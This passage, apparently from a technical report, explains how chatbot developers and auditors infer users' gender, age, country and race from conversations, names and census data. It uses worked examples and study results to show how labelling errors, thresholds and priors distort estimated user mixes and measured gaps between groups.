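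A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer, but these fit the pattern of errors. Some of the errors would probably occur even without stereotypes, because the model had to choose one gender. If most people who ask about Linux on a service are men, "man" is the most accurate single guess for each of them, and every woman who asks only about Linux gets the wrong label. The model could avoid this by giving a probability, but Zaman and Garimella asked only for labels.

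The American and British guesses are harder to explain this way, since nobody in the study lived in either country. However, the prompt allowed any country, and Llama placed 98 volunteers in the United States and 15 in Britain. The paper's introduction says that about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis were misidentified in this way, but that would be about 140 people, and the paper counts only 113 such guesses. Many of the other errors were less noticeable ones in which Llama labelled people from the other three countries as Indian. Its precision for India was 88%, which implies about 60 of these errors. The paper doesn't break them down by country, though Pakistanis seem the most likely to have been mislabelled.

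According to the paper, Brazilians mostly escaped because they wrote in Portuguese. That can't be the full explanation, since Llama's recall for them fell by 13 points as it read more of their messages.

### Comparison with search and video histories

Of the Indian volunteers, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of watched videos. They answered further questions about religion, education, income and how they had voted in 2024. The researchers also asked about caste but chose not to have a model infer it, because automated caste labels could cause harm. The table gives weighted F1 for each source.

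| Source | Age bracket | Education | Vote | Gender | Religion | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Videos watched | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Conversations worked best for inferring age, education and voting, probably because people explain their circumstances in them. Searches worked better for traits that people reveal through specific requests. YouTube searches for prayers and rituals pointed to religion, and Google searches for bridal wear or engineering exams suggested gender. But Llama misjudged gender when women searched for motorcycles or men searched for romantic songs.

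The gender differences are too small to mean much. This group included only 38 women, and Llama recognised 20 of them from ChatGPT histories and 23 from Google searches. It did not identify anyone aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

Llama's weighted F1 for gender from conversations was 0.88 in this smaller group and 0.76 in the full study, mainly because 82% of the smaller group were men. It recognised women hardly any better (53% against 50%). Weighted F1 could therefore differ greatly between audits of services with different mixes of users, even if the labels worked equally well for women on both services.

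Google runs a chatbot as well as Search and YouTube, so it could in principle combine a user's histories on all three, although the law may not allow it to infer demographic traits. Most other chatbot developers have only the conversations.

### How far the results carry over

The volunteers were paid workers from the online platform Clickworker. They were younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Zaman and Garimella think these differences may have made them easier to profile. They could also have made the women harder to recognise, if unusually many of the women had technical jobs. Clickworker recorded gender only as male or female, and the prompt allowed only those two answers, so the study can't show how Llama would label nonbinary users. The study also didn't test race.

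The main results also come from a single model, Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. In a preliminary check on 100 guesses per trait, three smaller open models did worse. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, guessed gender correctly 62% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama 3.3. By that trend, the much stronger models available in late 2026 should make fewer mistakes. They may pick up subtler clues and be less likely to assume that a fluent speaker is American.

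A stronger model still can't find information that isn't in the text. In the test on X profiles described earlier, OpenAI's newer GPT-5 chose the right age group for only about half the users, though it had much less text. Developers who want to use a current model should test it on their own users, including those who have written very little, whom Zaman and Garimella left out.

### Stated ages

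Age is the one trait for which many developers already have a self-report, the user's date of birth. This self-report is unusual because it affects what the user may do. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and up, and that those under 18 get a more restricted version. Users below either threshold therefore have a reason to overstate their age.

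False birth dates will tend to make users look older than they are, because few adults have any reason to pretend to be teenagers. Some adults may still invent a date to protect their privacy. An auditor who relied on stated ages would probably find too few minors and would count some 16-year-olds as young adults. Stated birth years are probably more reliable for older adults.

### OpenAI's age prediction

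In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model on ChatGPT's consumer plans to predict whether each account belongs to someone under 18, and it planned to extend this to the European Union some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, usual times of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics users discuss. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change with new activity.

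According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI has since August 2026 automatically moved an account into a separate version of the service if the user states an age of 13 to 17 or the model estimates that the user is under 18. That version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and content that promotes extreme dieting, and it shows no advertisements. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Once Persona confirms their age, OpenAI stops making age predictions for that account.

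The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that it had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The article put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so roughly 12 million of them would have passed as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* describes worry inside the company that these children could reach a planned mode for erotic content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version. OpenAI's help page acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates. The 12% figure may be out of date because the company has kept adjusting the model.

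### Why a protective system miscounts ages

OpenAI would rather misclassify adults as minors than the reverse. In *Building towards age prediction*, published before the launch, it promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about someone's age.

A simple calculation shows why this makes sense for safety. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a user is under 18. Restricting an adult causes some harm, *a*, and failing to restrict a minor causes a larger harm, *m*. The expected harm is lower if the system restricts everyone for whom

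p > a ÷ (a + m)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the system should restrict any user with more than a 10% chance of being a minor, even one who is 80% likely to be an adult. Letting users prove their age with a selfie lowers this threshold further, because it makes mistakes about adults easier to undo.

This rule is good for protecting children, but it can overstate how many users are minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. The system catches 88 of them, in line with the reported 12% error, and also restricts 90 of the 900 adults, a hypothetical rate of 10%. It would label 178 users as minors, putting their share at 17.8% instead of 10%. A developer could get an unbiased count by adding up each user's estimated probability of being a minor instead of counting labels, provided the probabilities were accurate on average.

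Age checks reduce only one of the two errors. Adults who object to the restrictions can prove their age, but a 15-year-old who has passed as an adult has no reason to object. If 60 of the 90 restricted adults verified their age, the number labelled as minors would fall to 118. That total is close to the true 100, but it would still include 30 adults and leave out 12 minors. The people who verify are also a poor validation sample, since many are adults whose habits resemble a teenager's.

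The labels are even less suitable for measuring differences in refusal rates between age groups. Accounts labelled under 18 get stricter content rules, so ChatGPT will refuse their requests more often because of the label. An auditor who compared predicted minors with predicted adults would partly be measuring OpenAI's policy for teenagers, including its effect on adults misclassified as minors. The system also separates users only at 18, so it can't be used to compare 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds. Stated dates of birth are probably better for that comparison, even though some are false.

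## Estimating group shares from imperfect labels

A method that labels most people correctly can still get the user mix badly wrong if it mistakes more women for men than men for women, or the reverse. The number of each kind of mistake depends on the mix as well as the method, because a service with mostly male users has more men than women to mislabel.

A developer that knows its method's error rates can use them to estimate a group's true share from the labels. It can also add up users' probabilities of belonging to the group instead of assigning each user a label. Either way, it needs self-reported group membership from people who resemble its users.

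### From the observed share to the true share

The calculation uses the method's recall for women and its false-positive rate, which is the share of men whom it labels as women. The share of users labelled as women is then

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The first term counts the women it recognised, and the second counts the men it mistook for women. Solving for the true share gives

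corrected share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and machine-learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count". *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

The appendix to Zaman and Garimella's study gives the exact counts behind the approximate matrix shown earlier, so we can try the formula on their ChatGPT users. Llama labelled 1,025 people and classified 237 of them (23%) as women, although women were 34% of the whole group.

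Among people with a label, Llama recognised 181 of 346 women, a recall of 0.523, and mistook 56 of 679 men for women, a false-positive rate of 0.082. The corrected share is therefore

(0.231 − 0.082) ÷ (0.523 − 0.082) = 0.338

This matches the true share of 34%, but the match was guaranteed because the error rates came from the same people, so it confirms only that the arithmetic is correct.

With these error rates, Llama's count would be right only on a service where about 15% of users are women.

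| True share of women | Share Llama would label as women |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 52% |

The table also shows that the labelled share changes less than the true share. If women's share of users rose from 15% to 50%, the labelled share would rise by only 15 points. Any difference between two years or two countries shrinks to 44% (recall minus the false-positive rate) of its true size, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

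### Error rates from the wrong people

Suppose a developer borrows these error rates for a service where half the users are women. Fewer of these women ask about software, so Llama correctly labels 70% of them. It still mislabels 8.2% of the men as women. Llama would label 39% of all users as women, which is 11 points too low, and the formula would change this to 70%, which is 20 points too high.

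Something similar happens within Zaman and Garimella's own data. Women made up 18% of the 212 Indian volunteers who also shared their search histories. Llama's recall for women in this group was about the same as in the full study, but the published rates imply that it mistook only about 5 of the 174 men for women, or 3%, compared with 8% in the full study. It therefore labelled 12% of the group as women. Correcting that figure with the full study's error rates lowers it to 8%, further from the true 18%, even though all 212 people were part of the full study.

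Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They used a program to detect which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, a sentence appeals to, and compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. For one value, the expert labels showed a difference of 10.2 percentage points between the share of manifesto sentences and the share of news sentences that appealed to it. The program's estimate of that difference, after the standard correction, was 30.4 points. The correction used the same error rates for both kinds of text, but among sentences that didn't appeal to the value, the program wrongly detected it in 8.1% of those from manifestos and 2.8% of those from news.

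Borrowed error rates are valid under prior probability shift, a term used by Moreo (2025) in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. The proportions of women and men may change, but the data the program uses to classify people must have the same distribution among women on the new service as among women in the validation sample, and likewise for men. A developer has little reason to expect this when it moves from paid volunteers to all its users, or from one country to another.

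Even error rates from the right population are uncertain if the validation sample is small. The formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this difference is small. For Llama the difference is 0.44, so a one-point error in the observed share becomes a 2.3-point error in the corrected share. If a service had millions of users, half of them women, error rates measured on a sample like Zaman and Garimella's would leave a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With 50 women and 50 men in the sample, it would be about 18 points.

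The formula can even return impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a language model's judgments about whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the error rates was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. A developer can tell that a negative share is wrong, but the 70% in the hypothetical example looks plausible.

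### Adding up group probabilities

A developer can avoid hard labels by adding up group probabilities, as in the earlier example of people named Myers. The total is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that 30% of the users given a 30% probability of being a woman are women. If 45% of them are, the developer will count too few women, and including more users won't correct the error.

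Yeste and Rosso compared several ways of counting with the same program. Counting a value as present when its probability was above 50% gave 39% too few cases. Using the threshold that gave the best F1 score produced 28% too many. Adding up the program's raw probabilities gave 14% too many, although they had scored as well calibrated on a standard test. Each probability was only slightly off, but most were too high. After the researchers recalibrated the probabilities on a separate set of labelled texts, the total was almost exactly right.

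Calibration applies to a particular population, so probabilities that are right on average across it can still be wrong for every part of it. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a database match a description. Across all descriptions, its probabilities added up to within 1% of the correct total. For descriptions that matched fewer than 1% of records, the sum was more than twice the correct number, and for those that matched over 20%, it was 10% too low. A chatbot developer's probabilities could likewise give the right number of women worldwide, but too many in countries where few users are women and too few where most are.

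### What hard labels do to small groups

Many programs that infer race calculate probabilities and then discard them, either by choosing the most probable group or by keeping only people above a threshold. Kozlowski and colleagues tested thresholds on the names of 1.6 million first authors of scientific papers in the United States. With a 90% threshold, every version they tried undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted white authors.

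This happens because Black and white Americans often share surnames. A 90% threshold keeps distinctive names such as Rodriguez (94% Hispanic) and Washington (92% Black) but discards the shared ones, and a lower threshold counts everyone with a shared name as white. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting each author fractionally, so that an author named Lee adds 0.44 to the Asian total, 0.37 to the white total and 0.17 to the Black total.

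The researchers didn't have self-reported race for the whole set of authors, so they measured the undercount against their own fractional totals. Those totals may also be wrong, because the researchers assumed that scientists named Lee have the same racial mix as all Americans named Lee.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, did have self-reports, for 6.4 million voters in North Carolina. They studied a widely used commercial voter file that gives each voter a probability for each of five groups and a label for the most probable one. Counting by label gave 28% fewer Black voters than the self-reports did, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. The table separates the error already in the probabilities from the error added by turning them into labels, with each figure given as a percentage of the group's self-reported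 size.

| Group | Error in summed probabilities | Added by labelling | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −16% | −12% | −28% |
| Asian | +11% | −31% | −20% |
| Native American | +64% | −97% | −33% |

The probabilities overstated the sizes of the Asian and Native American groups, but the labels still undercounted both. Members of a small group rarely have a higher estimated probability of belonging to it than to the majority, so few of them get its label. The researchers prove that labels can undercount a group even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. For example, if names were unrelated to race, every voter would get the label of the largest group.

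Labelling can also overstate groups other than white people. It overstated the number of Asian voters in Hawaii, where they are the largest group in the file, and the number of Black voters in Washington, DC. On a chatbot used mostly by men, the same process would tend to overstate the share of men.

Dong and colleagues propose a remedy they call matching. A program adds up the probabilities for each group to find how many people it should have. It then assigns exactly that many labels, choosing the set that best fits the individual probabilities. If ten voters each have a 30% probability of being Black and a 70% probability of being white, the program labels three Black and seven white.

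The next table compares matching to other rules for North Carolina. The last column is the sum of the absolute errors in the five groups' shares.

| Rule | Correct labels | Total error in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable group | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most probable group, if at least 80% likely | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 points |
| Random draw using each person's probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
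| Matching | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

The 80% threshold gave the most accurate labels but by far the least accurate group shares, partly because it left out 32% of voters. Matching halved the error in the shares with almost no loss of label accuracy. The remaining 7.4 points of error came from the probabilities, which matching can't fix.

Matching can also make the estimated shares less accurate. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with Greengard and Gelman's data, two of the models' probabilities severely undercounted white voters. Assigning each voter to the most probable group overstates the white share, which partly offset the undercount, so those labels came closer to the true mix than the matched ones.

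A developer that only wants to know its user mix doesn't need matching, because the matched labels reproduce the totals it already got by adding up the probabilities. Matching is useful when software used later accepts only one label per person. Dong and colleagues themselves recommend using the probabilities directly where possible.

### The pull of the national population

Probabilities based on a census contain an assumption, called a prior, about how common each group is. If a service's users differ from the national population, the prior pulls the estimated group shares towards the national ones.

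Suppose 10% of a country's people belong to an ethnic group, and a distinctive surname is held by 80% of the group's members and 5% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a person with the surname has a 64% probability of belonging to the group, and a person without it has a probability of about 2%. Now suppose the group makes up 40% of a chatbot's users. If people's surnames don't affect whether they join, 35% of users will have a distinctive surname. Averaging the national probabilities across all users gives an estimate of 24%, which is well below the true 40% and closer to the national 10%.

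The usual remedy is to repeat the calculation with the latest estimate as the new prior. Starting from 24%, the developer recalculates every user's probability and adds them up again, which gives 33%. Further rounds give 37% and 39%, and the estimate settles at 40%. The correction formula gives the same result in one step: (0.35 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40.

Both corrections assume that members of each group have the same mix of surnames on the service as in the country. Adding up the national probabilities without a correction instead assumes that people with the same surname are equally likely to belong to the group in both places. Moreo explains that each approach can be accurate when its assumption holds. In the example, the first assumption holds, so the correction works. If the service had attracted more people with distinctive surnames, whatever their ethnicity, the uncorrected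 total would be right and the correction would overshoot.

*SignalCount* tried this kind of correction because its estimates were too close to the average, but left it out of its system because it overcorrected in both directions. A developer can't tell from names alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

Filling in missing names with the census average also pulls estimates toward the national mix, and Kozlowski and colleagues warn against it. Asian people made up 5% of the census population they used but 24.5% of the American authors with a listed surname. If a fifth of names were missing and a researcher gave them all the census mix, the estimated Asian share would fall to about 21%. Kozlowski and colleagues instead recommend using the average for authors whose names are known, which is better but would still undercount Asian authors if their names were missing more often than others',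 as Dasanaike and Imai found for Asian voters.

The reference population should therefore be as close as possible to the people being measured. Greengard and Gelman studied registered voters, so they took each state's racial mix from a government survey of registered voters rather than the census of all residents. At Facebook, Chang, Rosenn and colleagues used names and census data in *ePluribus* to estimate the ethnic breakdown of the site's American users, and concluded that the user base had become more diverse over time.

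### Self-reports from the service's own users

It is safest to measure error rates on a random sample of the service's own users. But if nearly everyone in that sample tells the developer their gender, the developer already has a good estimate of the gender mix without inferring anyone's gender.

Inferred labels can make that estimate a little more precise. Suppose 45% of the sampled users say they are women, and Llama labels 28% of the sample as women but 30% of all users. The sample seems to contain slightly too few users whom Llama labels as women, so the developer can raise its estimate by the two-point difference, to 47%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version of this method that multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce random error. A weight of one half would give 46%.

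The sample measures Llama's errors on the population in question, so the method doesn't require its error rates to be the same elsewhere. But the gain is small when the labels are poor. With error rates like those in Zaman and Garimella's study and a service where half the users are women, the labels would reduce the survey's margin of error by about 12% at best, the same reduction as surveying 1,300 people instead of 1,000.

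Yeste and Rosso's results also suggest that inference improves the overall estimate only slightly. Their best estimate for the whole collection was off by about 0.2 percentage points per value, compared with about 0.3 points when assuming that the new texts had the same mix as the labelled ones.

Inference is more useful for parts of a population where the sample is small, provided the sample includes some self-reports from each part. Yeste and Rosso's texts came from nine languages. Counts that were within 1% of the correct total for all the languages combined were off by 16.5% for a typical language and by as much as 45% for one. When the researchers corrected each language's count using about 58 labelled texts in that language, the typical error fell to about 4%. Some of that improvement may come from adjusting for the annotators' habits, since a different team had labelled each language.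 For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a survey in every country for which the developer wants to publish a figure.

### Reweighting to a census

Many social-media researchers wanted to learn about the public, but the users they studied were not representative of it. If young men are over-represented on Twitter, a researcher can give each of them less weight and each older woman more, so that the sample resembles the census. This requires knowing each user's age and gender.

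Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built a tool called M3 for this purpose. M3 uses a Twitter account's display name, username, profile description and picture to estimate whether the account belongs to a person or an organisation and, for a person, their gender and which of four age groups they are in. It works in 32 languages. Because it doesn't use tweets, it can handle people who rarely post.

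The researchers first collected profiles with phrases such as "mother of two" in five languages and hid the revealing words so that the model had to learn other clues. They then used the picture-reading part, which doesn't depend on language, to label profiles in other languages, and trained the text-reading part on its most confident labels. They also translated profile descriptions word by word. During training they hid some of the inputs at random so that M3 would still work when an account had no picture.

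The table shows macro-F1, which averages the groups' F1 scores and gives every group the same weight.

| Test | Gender | Age group | Person or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly English profiles | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Profiles in 32 languages | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 32 languages, without pictures | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 32 languages, without text | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.89 |

The reference labels for the 32 languages came from paid annotators who looked at the same profiles and often disagreed about age. When the researchers gave M3 only one of an account's names, which is closer to what a chatbot developer has, its gender score on mainly English profiles fell to 0.83.

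Wang and colleagues then used M3 to estimate inclusion probabilities, the share of each group that uses Twitter. If 5% of women in their thirties use it, each woman of that age in the sample represents 20. They assigned 3.2 million users to small regions in 30 European countries and compared the counts with the 2011 census. To test the results, they left out one region at a time and predicted its population from its Twitter users.

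Predictions based only on the total number of users were off by 88% on average. Adding the inferred combinations of age and gender cut the error to 54%. The best model also used the census counts for each age and gender and cut the error to 33%, although some of that improvement may come from a change in the type of equation. When the researchers left out a whole country, the best model's error rose to 81%. Twitter's popularity with each group varied too much between countries for rates learned in one to work well in another.

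Reweighting produces estimates for the public, so it is usually the wrong tool for describing a service's own users. Suppose a chatbot has 700 men and 300 women among its users, in a country where women are half the population. If 40% of the women and 20% of the men ask it about their health, then 26% of all users do. Reweighting the users to match the census gives 30%, although the share among actual users is still 26%. The 30% is an estimate of how many people would ask about their health if everyone used the chatbot and the new users behaved like existing users of the same gender.

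Reweighting also can't reveal the user mix, because it forces the weighted share of women to 50% whatever the original share was, even if many of the labels are wrong. Agreement with the census is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. A developer that surveys its users can still use weights to correct for uneven response rates, but it should match the survey to its own records of all users, such as their country and how often they use the chatbot.

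Census figures can help compare how likely different groups are to use a chatbot, but the comparison depends on an accurate estimate of each group's share of users. In a country with equal numbers of women and men, if 34% of users are women, then women are about half as likely as men to use the service. If the developer relied on labels like Llama's and counted 23%, women would appear less than a third as likely.

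## How labelling errors distort measured gaps between groups

Mislabelling can shrink or widen a measured gap even when the estimated user mix is exactly right, as in the earlier example of 60 and 40 refusals. If the mislabelled users are typical of their own gender, the auditor can calculate how much the gap shrinks. If they aren't, the measured gap can even be the reverse of the true one.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

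Suppose a chatbot solves 85% of men's problems and 75% of women's, a true gap of 10 points. An auditor labels the users with a program whose precision is 76% for women and 79% for men, the figures for Llama on ChatGPT histories. Suppose also that mislabelled women succeed as often as other women, and likewise for men.

Of the people labelled as men, 79% are men and 21% are women, so their success rate is 0.79 × 85% + 0.21 × 75% = 82.9%. The same calculation for the people labelled as women gives 77.4%. The auditor measures a gap of 5.5 points. In general,

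measured gap = true gap × (precision for group A + precision for group B − 1)

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The factor in brackets is 0.55 here. It would be 1 if every label were right and 0 if the program assigned labels at random.

Under this assumption, labelling errors can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse one unless the labels are worse than random. But they make real gaps harder to detect. An auditor needs roughly three times as many users to distinguish a 5.5-point gap from chance as for a 10-point gap.

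The factor also depends on the user mix, because precision depends on it. If Llama's error rates stayed the same on a service where only 10% of users were women, its precision for women would fall to about 41%, and a true 10-point gap would appear as 3.6 points. An auditor comparing two countries could therefore report a smaller gap in the country with a smaller share of women among its users, even if the true gaps were equal.

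If the assumption holds, an auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor. But the assumption is doubtful for labels inferred from conversations, because Llama's errors were concentrated among women who asked about software, engineering and finance.

### When the topic affects both the label and the outcome

Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90% of technical prompts and 80% of all others, whoever sends them. Half of the men and half of the women send only technical prompts, and the rest send none. Both groups get a successful answer 85% of the time, so there is no true gap. A classifier that associates technical subjects with men labels everyone who sends technical prompts a man and everyone else a woman. The auditor finds success rates of 90% for "men" and 80% for "women", and reports a 10-point gap.

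These labels contain no information about gender. With equal numbers of women and men, the precision is 50% for each group, and the attenuation formula would predict a measured gap of zero. But the auditor has measured the difference between two kinds of prompt.

The same classifier can hide a real gap. Suppose the chatbot succeeds on 90% of men's prompts and 80% of women's, whatever the subject. Each labelled group is half men and half women, so both average 85%. If technical prompts are also harder than others, the measured gap favours women even though the real one favours men. The table shows all three cases, with positive gaps favouring men.

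| Case | Men, technical | Women, technical | Men, other | Women, other | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 | +10 |
| Hidden gap | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | +10 | 0 |
| Reversed gap | 85% | 75% | 95% | 85% | +10 | −10 |

Even a much more accurate classifier than this can mislead. Suppose it labels every man correctly and recognises women who send non-technical prompts, but mistakes women who send technical ones for men. Its accuracy would be close to Llama's, which recognised half of the women and nine-tenths of the men. In the case with no true gap, the auditor would find success rates of 80% for women and 86.7% for men.

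Comparing technical prompts only with other technical prompts doesn't help here, because none of the people who send them has the label "woman".

### Why chatbot records are prone to this

In chatbot records, the message used to infer a user's group is also the request the chatbot answers, so its subject, length, language and clarity can affect both the label and the quality of the reply. In lending, by contrast, a borrower's surname may suggest their ethnicity, but the lender has no reason to use it when deciding on a loan.

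Llama tended to label users who wrote fluent English without local slang as American. If a chatbot also gives better answers to fluent English, an auditor who relies on these labels will count some of the best-served Nigerian users as American. The Nigerians who are still labelled Nigerian will have worse results than Nigerian users as a whole, so the measured gap between the two countries could be too large.

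Errors in labels based on account names are less likely to be related to the outcome, because people rarely put their own name in a prompt, but they still can be. Genderize.io mislabelled 43% of Chinese women in the survey of scholars described earlier. If many women mislabelled in this way write to a chatbot in a second language and get worse answers, the audit will count their poor results as men's. The measured gap between men and women would then understate how much worse the chatbot serves women.

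An auditor with a validation sample can check for this. Among people who say they are women, the auditor compares the outcomes of those the program labelled as women with the outcomes of those it labelled as men or didn't label. The auditor then does the same for men. If the outcomes differ, the attenuation formula doesn't apply.

### How thresholds bias the gap

Lending regulators ran into this problem before chatbot developers did. After regulators used BISG in the Ally Financial case, critics pointed to studies in which it appeared to overstate racial gaps, but nobody had explained why. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains where the error comes from.

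They studied an auditor who applies a probability threshold *q* and leaves out everyone without a label. As the number of people grows, the error in the average outcome for group *u* approaches a fixed value:

μ̂q(u) − μ(u) → Δ₁(u)C₁(u) − Δ₂(u)C₂(u) + (Δ₁(u) − Δ₂(u))C₃(u)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ(u) | True average outcome for group *u* |
| μ̂q(u) | Average outcome for people labelled *u* |
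| Δ₁(u) | Average for people wrongly labelled *u*, minus the average for people correctly labelled *u* |
| Δ₂(u) | Average for members of *u* who didn't get the label, minus the average for people correctly labelled *u* |
| C₁(u) | Recall × (1 − precision) |
| C₂(u) | Precision × (1 − recall) |
| C₃(u) | (1 − recall) × (1 − precision) |

With two groups, the terms combine into a shorter expression:

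error = Δ₁(u) × (1 − precision) − Δ₂(u) × (1 − recall)

The error in the measured gap is the error for one group minus the error for the other. The Δ₁ term comes from outsiders the program includes in the group, and the Δ₂ term comes from members it leaves out. In the false-gap example, technical women do as well as technical men, so Δ₁ is zero for men. But the men the program leaves out succeed 10 points less often than those it recognises, and recall is 50%, so men's average is 5 points too high. Women's average is 5 points too low for the same reason.

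Chen and colleagues illustrate the two parts with invented lending policies. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The auditor labels everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group.

Under one policy, the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The two groups' true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor measures a gap of 100 points. The 60-point error comes entirely from differences between neighbourhoods.

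Under another policy, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of that group's applicants and 70% of the advantaged group's in the high-income area, and 30% and 20% in the low-income area. The true gap is still 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because more of its members live in the high-income area, but the auditor measures 46 points. Favouring the disadvantaged group makes the overstatement worse here, because the auditor counts some of the disadvantaged group's approvals as the advantaged group's.

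### Using probabilities in place of labels

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that they call the weighted estimator. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it:

μ̂W(u) = Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ) Yᵢ ÷ Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ)

Here *Yᵢ* is a person's outcome, *Aᵢ* is their true group, and *Zᵢ* is the proxy, such as a neighbourhood. A person with a 70% probability of being a woman adds 0.7 of their outcome to the women's total and 0.3 to the men's. Nobody is left out. (The paper's definition prints *a* where it should have *u*.)

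This estimator has a single source of error, provided the probabilities are right for the people in the data:

μ̂W(u) − μ(u) → −E[Cov(I(A = u), Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

*I(A = u)* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members do better than non-members with the same proxy value, and negative if they do worse. *E* averages the covariance over all proxy values. The weighted estimator is unbiased if outcomes are unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy value. If the advantaged group does better among people with the same proxy value, the estimator understates the gap.

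The table applies it to both lending policies. The weighted figures follow from the formula.

| Policy | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

In the three chatbot examples, where topic is the proxy, half of the people who send each kind of prompt are men, so everyone gets a 50% probability of being a man and the weighted gap is always zero. That is correct when the chatbot treats men and women alike, but it misses the 10-point gap in the other two cases. A developer that infers gender from topics could use weights to avoid reporting a false gap, but it would not learn whether the chatbot gives women worse answers than men on the same topic.

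In principle, the weighted estimator could work unusually well for chatbot refusals. Chen and colleagues point out that the condition for an unbiased estimate holds automatically when an algorithm makes the decision and the proxy includes everything the algorithm used. Suppose a chatbot decides whether to refuse using only the text of a conversation, and a program calculates each user's probability of being a woman from that same text. Two users with identical text then have the same chance of a refusal, whatever their gender.

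In practice, the program would have to give accurate probabilities for every kind of conversation, which is a much stronger requirement than being right on average. It would also need any other information the chatbot used, such as saved memories of the user. The argument applies better to refusals than to user ratings or task success, because ratings and success also depend on the user, not only on the reply. Newer estimators such as BIRDiE rely on a different assumption.

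### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on American mortgage records from 2011 and 2012. Applicants had reported their own race, so the true gaps were known. The public records contained no surnames, so the researchers used only the racial mix of adults in each applicant's census tract as the proxy.

Labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimate for white applicants was accurate, but the estimates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low. Among Black and Hispanic applicants, the threshold kept mainly those who lived in tracts where their own group was a large majority, and they were approved less often than those who lived elsewhere.

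The overstatement grew with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor who chose 90% to get more accurate labels would have got a worse estimate of the gap.

A 50% threshold is still not a safe choice. In the study, two errors partly offset each other at low thresholds. Differences between tracts inflated the gap, while differences between neighbours reduced it. The balance could easily be different for another lender or for a chatbot.

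The weighted estimator understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The true gaps therefore lay between the two estimates. An auditor can't assume the same elsewhere, because both estimates are too high under the policy that favours the disadvantaged group.

The results for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants were less consistent. Labels overstated or understated their gap with white applicants depending on the threshold, and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low. These applicants were more likely to live in mixed areas, and their economic differences from white people were smaller. The errors measured for one minority group may therefore poorly predict the errors for another.

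Some of the weighted estimator's error could also come from the census probabilities, since mortgage applicants may have a different racial mix from all adults in their tract.

### An advertising audit that misses real skew

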